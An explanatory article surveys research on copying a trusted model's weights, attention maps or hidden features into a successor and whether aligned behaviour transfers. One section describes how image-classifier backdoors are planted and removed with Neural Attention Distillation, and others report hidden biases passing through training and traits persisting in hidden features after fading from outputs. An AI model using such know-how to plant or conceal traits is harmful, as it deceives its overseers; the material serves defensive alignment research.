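# Copying internal structure from a trusted AI model into its successor

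## What does it mean to copy a trusted model's internal structure?

Copying internal structure from one AI model into another means training the new model so that some of its inner workings, and not just its answers, come from the old one. A developer might do this when replacing a trusted model with a stronger one, called its successor. A trusted model is one that its developers believe, on the evidence they have, to be aligned (roughly, to act as they intend), though they may be wrong. They must instil and check good behaviour again in the successor, which is harder to check because it can do more. Copying part of the old model might save some of that work. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, hope that small, well-aligned models can serve as "alignment seeds" for larger ones, but warn that biased or harmful behaviour in the old model may carry over to the new one.

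We need experiments to find out whether a successor built this way takes on the older model's behaviour or only its abilities. We also need some terms to state that question precisely.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long series of calculations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers used in those calculations, and training sets their values. A large language model has billions of weights. The calculations are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The numbers that the middle layers compute for a given input are the network's hidden features, also called activations or representations. Unlike the weights, hidden features change with each input.

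Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, the words or word pieces that make up a text. For each text they produce attention maps, tables of proportions that show how much each token draws on every other. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately.

Training from scratch begins with random initialisation, which sets the weights to random numbers. Two models with different random starts usually end up with different weights even when they behave alike, so the thousandth weight in one has no particular relation to the thousandth in the other. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, usually a much smaller set. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The terms "student" and "teacher" also apply when the student copies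 the teacher's internal structure instead of its outputs.

### What a developer can copy

One option is to copy attention maps, so that the student learns to spread its attention over a text as the teacher does. Another is to train the student to imitate the teacher's hidden features, which is called feature matching. Two networks rarely have layers of the same width, so feature matching needs either a small trained map between the layers or a similarity measure that doesn't depend on width. Pogoncheff and Beyeler use such a measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

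The most literal way to copy a model's internal structure is to copy its weights. In weight inheritance, the new model starts from some or all of the old model's weights. A developer who thinks the good behaviour came from fine-tuning can instead subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, and add the difference to another model's weights.

Imitation of outputs is the comparison case, because it is simple and copies no structure directly. If distillation passes on a behaviour just as well, there is little reason to reach inside the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, write the usual loss (the quantity that training makes small) as

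(1 − α) × error on the true labels + α × divergence from the teacher's output probabilities,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts.

These options have different requirements. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose method UNLOCK moves reasoning skills between language models, sort transfer methods by where the change happens. Changing weights usually requires two models with compatible architectures, or else pruning or corrective training. Changing outputs requires models that split text into the same tokens, and several models have to run for every token generated. Changing hidden features avoids both requirements but needs a translation from one model's feature space into the other's.

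### Three ways a copy acts as a prior

A prior is a preference for some solutions over others that a model has before it trains on the new data. Copied structure can supply this preference as a starting point, a penalty or a frozen part.

A developer can use the trusted model as a starting point by loading its weights into the successor and continuing to train. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) describes this, combined with stopping the training early, as an implicit bias towards the initial solution. However, nothing forces the weights to stay near their initial values. In the paper's image classifiers, some weights moved far from those values during fine-tuning, and the models lost knowledge they had started with.

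Freezing is the strict form of copying, in which the developer copies some layers and keeps them fixed during further training. Later layers can still change, and may use the copied features in new ways.

A penalty sits between the two. The student may move away from the teacher, at a price:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance between student structure and teacher structure.

The number λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes distance from the old model. Li and colleagues use the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones, a penalty they call L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), whereas ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. One of their variants gives a larger penalty for changing the weights to which the old model's predictions are most sensitive. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's loss has the same general form, with 1 − CKA as the distance.

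Starting a network from old weights has a different effect from penalizing it for moving away from them. Li and colleagues discuss earlier work that started a network from random weights, used a penalty to pull it towards old ones, and concluded that the result was much like learning from scratch. When Li and colleagues used the old weights as both the starting point and the penalty's target, they found consistent gains over standard fine-tuning.

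The penalty can be interpreted exactly as a prior over the new model's weights. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights, times the prior probability of the weights. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the task loss is the negative log-probability of the data, then adding λ × distance amounts to assuming a prior proportional to exp(−λ × distance), and the weights with the lowest total loss are the most probable ones. For L2-SP, this prior is a bell curve centred on the old model's weights. The prior for feature matching is looser because the distance depends only on the matched layers and the inputs that the developer feeds to both networks, so very different students can have equally small distances.

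A model with one weight, θ, shows how such a prior behaves. Suppose the trusted model has θ = 0, and each of n new examples fits best at θ = 1, with a squared error for missing it. Training then minimises

n(θ − 1)² + λθ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = n/(n + λ). With λ = 10, θ is 0.5 after ten examples, halfway between the old model and the new data. After 990 examples, θ is 0.99 and hardly anything of the old model remains, because the prior's strength λ stays fixed while n grows.

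That holds when the loss sums the errors. Many training set-ups average them instead, as *T-GD* (2020) does when it applies L2-SP to a detector of AI-generated images. The toy problem then becomes (θ − 1)² + λθ², which has its minimum at 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.09 for λ = 10, for any n. Averaging with a fixed λ is the same as summing with a penalty that grows in proportion to n. So whether more data will override the old model's influence may depend on whether the loss sums or averages the errors.

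The toy model also shows the main reason to hope that copying could pass on behaviour. When n = 0, the estimate is θ = 0, the trusted value. In a real network, n corresponds to the amount of data relevant to the property in question, and a large corpus of code or mathematics may contain little evidence about, for example, when to refuse a request. Where the new data provide no evidence, the prior determines the result, and this applies equally to flaws that nobody noticed in the trusted model.

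A prior can also make results worse. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) compared L2-SP with ordinary weight decay on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet, the photo collection used to train the original model, and L2-SP did worse.

Language-model training also uses penalties of this sort. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested two. The first shrinks the weights of an adapter, a small trainable addition to a fixed base model, which pulls the combined model back towards the base. The second is part of direct preference optimisation, a method of training on preferred and rejected answers, and penalises divergence from a reference model's outputs. In these experiments, both penalties increased subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a hidden bias from its training data, although one might expect them to keep unwanted traits out.

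### Capability and behavioural property

A capability is something a model can do, such as classifying images or solving equations. A behavioural property is how it tends to act across situations, such as refusing harmful requests or favouring certain values. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and calls what a system "tends" to do its "propensity".

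Capabilities and propensities also differ in their mathematics. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the steepness, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so more ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the result. Success is then likely only when θ, which now measures the propensity, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, though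 both may be able to calculate the averages. In the paper's experiments, models of similar ability differed predictably in performance because their propensities differed.

This matters for copying because the successor's ordinary training already rewards capability. A copied structure that speeds up learning will look like a success on most benchmarks, whether or not it also transfers any behaviour. Balasubramanian and colleagues state that they use "capability" and "behavior" interchangeably, which adds to the confusion. They tested step-by-step reasoning and mathematics, so their results are evidence about abilities but provide little evidence about refusals or values.

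Much of the direct evidence on structural copying concerns the robustness of image classifiers to corrupted pictures, a property that fits neither category well. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. Robustness is an ability insofar as it is measured by average accuracy on the damaged images, and across the early architectures it improved along with accuracy on clean images. From the classifier AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and a corruption error score that sets AlexNet at 100 fell to 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich judged the robustness gains of that period "mostly explained by accuracy improvements", since ResNet-50 lost slightly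 more accuracy than AlexNet when images were corrupted.

But accuracy on clean images only loosely predicts accuracy on corrupted ones. In the same tests, another classifier, DenseNet-121, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but had a better corruption score (73.4). *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of 326 classifiers, found a much larger difference in robustness between models with similar clean accuracy. It compared 19 architectures under standard training and under a newer recipe that runs for 600 passes through the data. Average clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 79% and 80%. On corrupted images, the standard versions kept half of their clean accuracy, while those trained with the newer recipe kept 6%. One remedy is to measure effective robustness, which *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020)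 defines as accuracy on altered data beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts.

Robustness therefore resembles a behavioural property because the training recipe can change it without changing clean accuracy. It also resembles a capability because more is better, with no ideal range. Pogoncheff and Beyeler count it as "aligned behavior", which is a loose use of the term, since a classifier that mislabels a dog in fog has failed at its task, whereas a chatbot that refuses to help with a poison usually could have answered. If robustness passes from teacher to student, something beyond clean accuracy has transferred. That is an encouraging sign that refusals and values could transfer too, but it doesn't test whether they do.

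### Four checks on a claim that behaviour carried over

Testing the effect of copied structure first requires a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way, from the same start, but without that structure. Mason-Williams and colleagues show why this matters in a study of more than 4,000 small and mid-sized models for images, audio and text, which compared distilled students with two controls. One control trained on its own from the teacher's starting weights. The other was distilled from a dummy teacher that gives every class the same probability and so carries no information. In one set of image classifiers, the independent control reached 64.0% accuracy, the best distilled students 64.4% and the best students of the dummy teacher 65.7%, so the accuracy gain did not require a real teacher. Students of the real teacher did become more like it, however. They disagreed with it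 on as few as 13.6% of test images, against 19.6% for the independent control, and the extra agreement was mostly on images the teacher got wrong.

The developer also needs an equally capable teacher that lacks the property. Suppose a student of the trusted model refuses more harmful requests than the control does. The teacher's tendency to refuse may have carried over, or the teacher may have made the student better at recognising what a request is about. The second explanation is plausible because safety scores often track general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across some two dozen chat models, and many of the safety scores rose and fell with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, while capability benchmarks correlate with one another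 at 67.5% on average. If a student of the teacher without the property refuses just as often, the property did not come from the trusted model.

Tests should use inputs unlike those in the transfer data, since a student can match its teacher only on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a classifier on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. Pogoncheff and Beyeler provide a good example of such a test. Their teachers were trained on 15 kinds of image corruption, their students saw only clean images during the transfer, and the test used four other kinds of corruption. For a language model, the equivalent would be testing on new topics, languages and attack styles, or on long tasks with tools when the transfer data were short chats.

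Finally, the developer should retest the successor after further training, which usually follows copying. Pogoncheff and Beyeler note that aligned behaviour is easily lost in fine-tuning. A retest that examines only outputs can also miss a trait that remains inside the model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through three lineages of language models, each ten student generations long. The share of answers that expressed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth, but a probe of the hidden features in a late layer still found about 57% of the original teacher's signal. These rates may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which differs from repeated copying. Still, a trait can fade from a model's answers faster than from its hidden features, so a developer has to examine both to know whether an unwanted trait has gone.

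## What does copying a teacher's attention patterns pass on?

Attention maps are attractive to copy because people can inspect them to see, for instance, whether a classifier relies on the dog or on the lawn behind it. Most experiments on copying them use image classifiers, where copying passes on much of the teacher's accuracy if the two networks have similar architectures, and perhaps some of its robustness. There seem to be no published tests of whether copying attention passes on refusals, honesty or values in language models.

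### Two quantities called attention

In a convolutional network, the usual image classifier before transformers, each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture. Every filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of its response at each position. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, reduced the many channels of a layer to one spatial map. In the version they mostly used, the entry at each position is the sum of the squared channel values there:

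map = |A₁|² + |A₂|² + … + |A_C|²,

where A₁ to A_C are the layer's C channels. The map shows where the layer responds strongly, but not what it responds to. A position where two channels hold 3 and 4 gets the same entry, 25, as a position where they hold 5 and 0.

To train a student, they flattened its map and the teacher's into two lists of numbers, q_S and q_T, rescaled each list to length 1, and penalised the distance between them:

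loss = error on the true labels + (β/2) × sum over layers of ‖ q_S/‖q_S‖ − q_T/‖q_T‖ ‖.

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, adding the penalty cut one student's error from 8.77% to 7.93%. Matching all the channels directly gave 8.51%, while ordinary distillation of outputs did better than either, at 7.41%. On ImageNet, a larger student's error fell from 30.4% to 29.3%, compared with 26.1% for the teacher. Zagoruyko and Komodakis judged their students by error rates and speed of learning, so their results are only about ability.

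A transformer's attention is a different quantity. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value vector (which has nothing to do with ethical values). With these stacked into tables Q, K and V, the layer computes

attention map = softmax(QKᵀ), and output = attention map × V.

QKᵀ scores every query against every key. Each row of scores belongs to one token, and the softmax turns that row into proportions that add up to 1. (In practice, layers first divide the scores by a constant.) A layer has several "heads", each with its own map of these proportions. In a vision transformer, most tokens are square patches of the image.

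Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, copied these maps with a cross-entropy loss. If a row of the teacher's map is t and the student's is s, the loss for that row is

−(t₁ ln s₁ + t₂ ln s₂ + …).

Training sums this cross-entropy over the copied maps and uses the total, weighted by λ, as a penalty. Suppose the teacher's row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The cross-entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.986. A perfect copy would still score 0.802, which is the cross-entropy of the teacher's row with itself, or its entropy. The remaining 0.184 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch and is zero when the rows are identical.

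A student can copy the teacher's attention map perfectly and still produce a different output. Take the same row, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and let each value vector be a single number. If the teacher's three values are 10, 0 and 0, its output is 7. If the student's values are 0, 0 and 10, its output is 1. The map fixes only the weight given to each value vector, so the student still has to learn the value vectors themselves, along with everything its MLP layers do.

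### The 2024 case for attention alone

Despite that gap, Li, Tian and colleagues found that attention maps were enough to recover the benefit of pre-training on ImageNet. Their main teacher was a large vision transformer pre-trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden patches of pictures without using labels. The students started from random weights and learned to classify images in one of two ways.

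In attention copy, the student uses the teacher's attention maps and learns everything else, so both networks must run even after training. In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps and the loss penalises differences from the teacher's, so the developer can discard the teacher after training. The comparison models were a network trained from scratch and one fine-tuned from all the teacher's weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on four sets of altered or unfamiliar ones.

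| Test images | From scratch | Attention copy | Attention distillation | Fine-tuned from all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 32.0 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 51.9 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

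A control with an untrained teacher shows that the content of the attention maps mattered. Copying this teacher's random attention gave 72.7%, and distilling it gave 76.3%, both well below training from scratch.

By CKA, the similarity score from 0 to 1, the students' hidden features were about as unlike those of the fine-tuned model as the features of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that they made different mistakes. Matching accuracy is therefore not enough for a developer who wants the successor to act like the trusted model, because the student reached that accuracy with different internal features and may behave differently in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

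In the table, the distilled and fine-tuned models are equally accurate on ordinary images, but the distilled model does worse on all four other sets. A difference in general ability can't easily explain this gap. Fine-tuning from the full weights preserved some robustness that copying the attention maps did not.

Copied attention also helped less when the new task used different pictures. On a 2017 collection of photographs of plants and animals, Li, Tian and colleagues got 49.7% accuracy when training from scratch, 69.3% with attention distillation and 75.9% with fine-tuning.

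### The 2026 re-test

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer. Attention transfer helped for seven families: DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM. It hurt for the other four: DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers (extra tokens), CLIP and BEiTv2. Compared with training from scratch, the largest gain was 13.9 percentage points and the largest loss was 5.1. Both came from attention copy, but the two methods helped with the same teachers and hurt with the same teachers. The 2024 study did not include any of the four families for which transfer hurt.

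These runs lasted only 20 passes through the data, so the failures might have been due to slow learning. Qin and colleagues extended attention distillation to 100 passes for four small teachers, and some teachers still helped their students while others still harmed them. They then tested these students on the same four sets of unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-A, the student trained from scratch scored 9.2%, the student of DeiT 17.6% and the student of DINOv2 6.0%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the scores were 22.1%, 29.7% and 19.5%. The help or harm therefore extended to unfamiliar images. But the students also differed in ordinary accuracy, so these figures don't show that robustness transferred separately from ability.

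The two papers describe attention copy differently. Qin and colleagues define it as copying and freezing the teacher's attention projection weights, which turn hidden features into queries, keys and values. Inside a student, those weights would act on the student's own features, so its attention maps would generally differ from the teacher's. But they later write that under attention copy the student's maps are the teacher's "by construction", which fits the 2024 method of using a live teacher. It is unclear which version produced the results. If the weights were frozen, attention copy may have failed because the student never reproduced the teacher's maps. Attention distillation has the same definition in both papers and failed for the same four families, so the main finding holds either way.

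To locate the problem, Qin and colleagues started students with the teacher's attention weights, its MLP weights, both or neither, and then trained the whole network. These students inherited weights rather than copying attention maps, but the experiment separates the effects of attention and the MLPs. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher | Neither | Attention only | MLP only | Both |
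|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (small) | 66.0 | 71.7 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| DINOv2 (small) | 65.3 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| CLIP (base) | 70.3 | 69.4 | 74.7 | 80.1 |

The MLP weights helped with every teacher, and always more than the attention weights did. The attention weights alone hurt performance with DINOv2 and CLIP, and Qin and colleagues conclude that the attention pathway is the cause. But with the same two teachers, attention and MLP weights together did better than MLP weights alone, by 5.4 points for CLIP, so the attention weights did help when combined with the rest of the network they were trained in.

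Qin and colleagues found a remedy that supports the same conclusion. The failing teachers have parts that the standard student lacks. DINOv2 has LayerScale, a set of learned multipliers on each layer's output. CLIP has an extra normalisation step. BEiTv2 has LayerScale and a learned adjustment to attention that depends on the distance between patches. Qin and colleagues added these parts to the student with random starting values, so that no further knowledge came from the teacher. With the small DINOv2 as teacher, accuracy under attention copy rose from 3.2 points below that of the student without transfer to 13.7 points above it. Under distillation, it rose from 1.5 points below to 10.2 above. With BEiTv2, transfer still did harm when the student had only one of the two parts, but when it had both, attention copy gained 17.9 points. The parts did not help by themselves, since they lowered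 accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points in students trained from scratch.

The mismatch also appeared in the attention maps. Under distillation, the standard student of the small DINOv2 matched its teacher almost perfectly in the first nine layers, then diverged sharply in the last three. Multiplying the penalty on those three layers by ten increased the loss of accuracy from 1.5 points to 8.6. A larger λ increased both the gains from compatible teachers and the harm from incompatible ones. A developer who increases the penalty to fix a poor copy may therefore make the successor worse.

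Two limits matter for applying this to successors. Qin and colleagues did not pre-train pairs of teachers that differ only in the suspect parts, which would be the cleanest test of their explanation. They also used teachers and students of the same size. Li, Tian and colleagues had suggested moving attention from a small model to a larger one, since the size of an attention map depends on the number of tokens, not the network's width. Developers care most about this case because a successor is usually larger than its predecessor. It often has a revised architecture too, which is where the re-test found problems.

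### Does better copying bring more robustness?

The 2024 students might have been less robust because they copied their teacher's attention patterns imperfectly. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, checked this by directly measuring how closely students' attention patterns matched their teacher's. The experiment used small vision transformers, 100 of ImageNet's classes and one MAE teacher, with three runs each of training from scratch, fine-tuning and attention distillation.

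Attention distillation copied the teacher's attention maps almost exactly. On new images, the average KL divergence between the student's maps and the teacher's was 0.017 after attention distillation, 1.65 after fine-tuning and 2.15 after training from scratch. The fine-tuned models' divergence was about a hundred times that of the distilled students, even though they had started with the teacher's weights.

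Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on the four unfamiliar image sets divided by accuracy on ordinary images. When training stopped because ordinary accuracy had levelled off, the distilled students kept 44% to 48% of their accuracy and the fine-tuned models kept 49% to 50%. When the distilled students completed their planned training, they kept about 49%. Their gap with the fine-tuned models fell below one percentage point, the threshold fixed in advance, in two of the three runs and was 1.1 points in the third. The attention maps hardly changed during the extra training, so the added robustness must have come from the parts that the students were learning for themselves.

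An intervention led to the same conclusion. Ponnock added a penalty that made the attention of different tokens less alike, which shifted this measure by half the gap between the distilled and fine-tuned models. Robustness did not detectably change, though with three runs per setting the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points.

It is unclear how much robustness copied attention adds. Models trained from scratch kept about 42% of their accuracy, well below the fully trained distilled students. But they were also less accurate on ordinary images, at 85% against 88%, and this measure of robustness doesn't fully remove the effect of ability. On artificially corrupted images, the fully trained distilled students scored lowest, at about 0.71, compared with 0.72 for one model trained from scratch and 0.75 for one fine-tuned model. This evidence is weak because each comparison group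 had only one model, but it doesn't support the idea that a robust teacher's attention makes a student robust to corruption.

### Removing backdoors with a cleaner teacher's attention

The strongest evidence that matching attention can change a specific behaviour comes from convolutional networks with backdoors. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and labels them all as one class, so the network learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such backdoors using the spatial maps of Zagoruyko and Komodakis.

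Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) needs only a small set of clean images. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on them, which weakens the backdoor. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original backdoored network is the student. The student trains on the same images, with a penalty for differing from the teacher's spatial maps.

With 5% of the clean training data, NAD reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reduced it to 37.36%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83.50% to 80.83% with NAD and to 80.61% with fine-tuning, so NAD's advantage did not come from damaging the network more. With 1% of the data, the attacks still succeeded 35.93% of the time after NAD.

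The student ended up cleaner than networks cleaned, like the teacher, by fine-tuning alone, so NAD did more than pass on the teacher's state. Training for too long undid some of the benefit because the student began to fit what remained of the teacher's backdoor, and Li, Lyu and colleagues recommend stopping early. The choice of teacher also mattered, since attack success fell only slightly when they used the backdoored network as the teacher and the fine-tuned one as the student.

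Teachers with other architectures also worked. Against BadNets, an attack that puts a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, five teachers trained from scratch on the clean images cut attack success from 100% to between 3% and 5%. The students' accuracy fell further, from 85.65% to between 74.5% and 79.1%, because the teachers themselves were only 61% to 65% accurate.

Summing the channels seems to matter. In another test against BadNets, matching spatial maps cut attack success to 3.81%, while matching the raw channels left it at 98.44%. Li, Lyu and colleagues explain that clean images barely activate the backdoor's neurons, so comparing channel by channel does little to correct them, whereas a summed map exposes them to the overall mismatch. This can only be part of the explanation. The gradient of a squared activation is zero when the activation is zero, so a neuron that clean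 images never activate gets no correction from the summed map either.

NAD has a mixed record in later tests, most of them by researchers presenting new attacks:

- *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports that NAD cut its attack's success to 6.9% on CIFAR-10, but with accuracy on clean images down to 36.5%. A network that misclassifies most pictures will also miss the attacker's target, so the low attack rate means little.
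- *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) compared many settings of NAD. In one set of networks, the mildest setting removed BadNets almost completely at 97.1% accuracy. An attack that blends a pattern into the whole image kept a success rate above 99% until accuracy began to fall, and disappeared only when accuracy was down to 55.7%. In another set of networks, NAD brought every attack down to about 6% or less without such a collapse.
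- *Invisibility Cloak* (2024), which attacks systems that locate people's limbs in pictures, found that NAD greatly weakened the backdoor and preserved normal performance, but did not remove the backdoor entirely.

NAD has performed worse in tests on transformers. In *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024), the success rate of an attack on a pre-trained vision transformer stayed above 96% after NAD, but this was a weak test because the researchers applied NAD only at the layer that first encodes the image. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) adapted NAD to the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures. Attack success fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the score on clean questions fell by 3.28 points.

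Because the teacher and student in standard NAD start as the same network, and the goal is to erase one narrow behaviour, NAD doesn't show that good behaviour can be transferred to a successor, even where it works. It also uses the summed spatial maps of convolutional networks, so it is not evidence about copying a transformer's softmax attention.

### Language models

Researchers copy attention between language models for other purposes. *LoLCATs* (2024) converted Llama 3.1 405B to a form of attention that needs less compute by training the new attention layers to reproduce the old ones' maps and outputs, which shows that the technique works on very large models. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trains a model to attend as it would if it could also see a worked solution, in order to improve its reasoning.

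*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) tested whether copied attention makes a student's outputs more like the teacher's by inserting maps from a teacher into a student translation model's attention. In some cases, this raised the match between the student's translations and the teacher's by 20 to 30 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared wording. But the researchers computed each map from the teacher's finished translation, so the maps may have revealed part of that translation to the student.

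*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared the attention patterns of the language model GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, its smaller distilled version. For layers paired at the same relative depth, the average cosine similarity was 0.894, where 1 means identical. This structural similarity doesn't show what the attention patterns do or whether the two models behave alike.

*Stuck on "A"* (2026) comes closest to testing whether values are passed on. It replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in a small language model with a kind that needs less compute, and reports that "persona alignment", the character trained into the model, can survive the conversion. However, the persona may have survived in the weights that the converted model reuses from the original, so the result doesn't show that the attention patterns passed it on.

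Copying attention alone may not pass on refusals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces refusal in several language models to a pathway that runs from attention to the MLP layers, which contribute more to producing the refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models and found that MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights did. A student with copied attention maps would still have to learn what its MLP layers should do with a harmful request.

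A developer could directly test whether copying attention maps passes on a tendency to refuse harmful requests by training two matched students. One student would learn to copy the attention maps of a chat model that refuses such requests, and the other would copy those of an equally capable model that doesn't. The training data would contain no examples of refusal.

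## What does matching a teacher's hidden features pass on?

A student that matches its teacher's hidden features copies more of what the teacher computes than one that matches its attention maps, because the features are the information itself and the maps only fix where the network draws it from. Image classifiers trained to match features have picked up some of their teacher's robustness, its judgements of which pictures look alike, and its particular mistakes. The outcome depends heavily on whether the teacher has the property and on how the developer measures the match. The few tests on language models so far concern abilities.

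### Matching feature values through a trained map

Feature matching began as a way to train very deep students with few filters per layer. These networks were hard to train, and imitating the teacher's outputs helped less as the student got deeper. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) therefore gave the student a target halfway through the network. This target, called a hint, is the output of a chosen teacher layer, and the student layer that learns from it is called the guided layer.

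A small trained map r turns the student's features into a prediction of the teacher's. For an input x, the loss is

½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²,

where u(x) and v(x) are the lists of features in the teacher's and the student's layer. Training had two stages. In the first, the student's layers up to the guided one learned from this loss alone, together with r. In the second, the whole student learned from the true labels and the teacher's outputs, and the hint played no further part. Hints in this original form were therefore a starting point and not a lasting penalty.

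On CIFAR-10, a student with about 2.5 million weights reached 91.61% accuracy, while its teacher, with about 9 million, reached 90.18%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the student scored 64.96% and the teacher 63.54%. Romero and colleagues also tried using the true labels as the halfway target, but the student failed to learn. When they attached labels to every layer instead, it reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. The teacher's features evidently helped in a way that labels did not, though all of these tests measured only accuracy.

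### Matching geometry with CKA

CKA compares only how the two networks arrange their inputs, ignoring individual feature values. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a measure of similarity between networks, and others later used it as a training target.

Take n inputs. Let U be a table with one row per input and one column per teacher feature, and let V be the same for the student, possibly with a different number of columns. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The product UUᵀ is then an n × n table that records how alike the teacher's features are for every pair of inputs, and VVᵀ does the same for the student. Linear CKA treats these two tables as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which simplifies to

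CKA = ‖VᵀU‖² / (‖UᵀU‖ × ‖VᵀV‖).

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Rotating all the student's features together leaves this score unchanged. If V = UR for a rotation R, then RRᵀ is the identity, so VVᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. The raw values may no longer match anywhere, but the similarity between each pair of inputs does not change.

A small example shows how CKA differs from a hint. Suppose the teacher has two features, with values (1, 0) for input A, (−1, 0) for B, (0, 2) for C and (0, −2) for D. The table compares three students, with squared errors summed over the four inputs.

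| What the student does to the teacher's features | Error in raw values | Error after the best linear map | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates them by 90 degrees | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Multiplies the first feature by 10 | 162 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Loses the first feature | 2 | 2 | 0.97 |

Both methods allow for rotation, as they should, because networks with different random starts can't be expected to line up feature by feature. A hint with a linear map also allows for any stretching, because the map can undo it, but CKA penalises stretching. Kornblith and colleagues defend this penalty by arguing that the directions in which features vary most are similar across separately trained networks, and that their scale affects how a network learns.

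The last row shows a weakness of CKA. That student cannot tell A from B and still scores 0.97, because CKA depends mostly on the features that vary most. If a behavioural property relied on a feature with little variation, a student could lose the property while its CKA score barely dropped. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports the same problem with synthetic data adjusted to resemble recordings of brain activity. A CKA score near 1 did not guarantee that the data carried the task information found in the recordings.

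Ignoring rotation also makes CKA a poor objective for fitting features into an already trained network, according to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). A rotated solution scores just as well, but the network's later layers cannot use it. A student avoids this problem if its later layers keep training while its features change.

### Trained and untrained guides

A teacher's features reflect both what it has learned and how its layers are built. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, separated the two by matching some students to a trained teacher and others to a teacher with random weights. They call the teacher a guide, and their loss is

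task loss + sum over matched layers of (1 − CKA).

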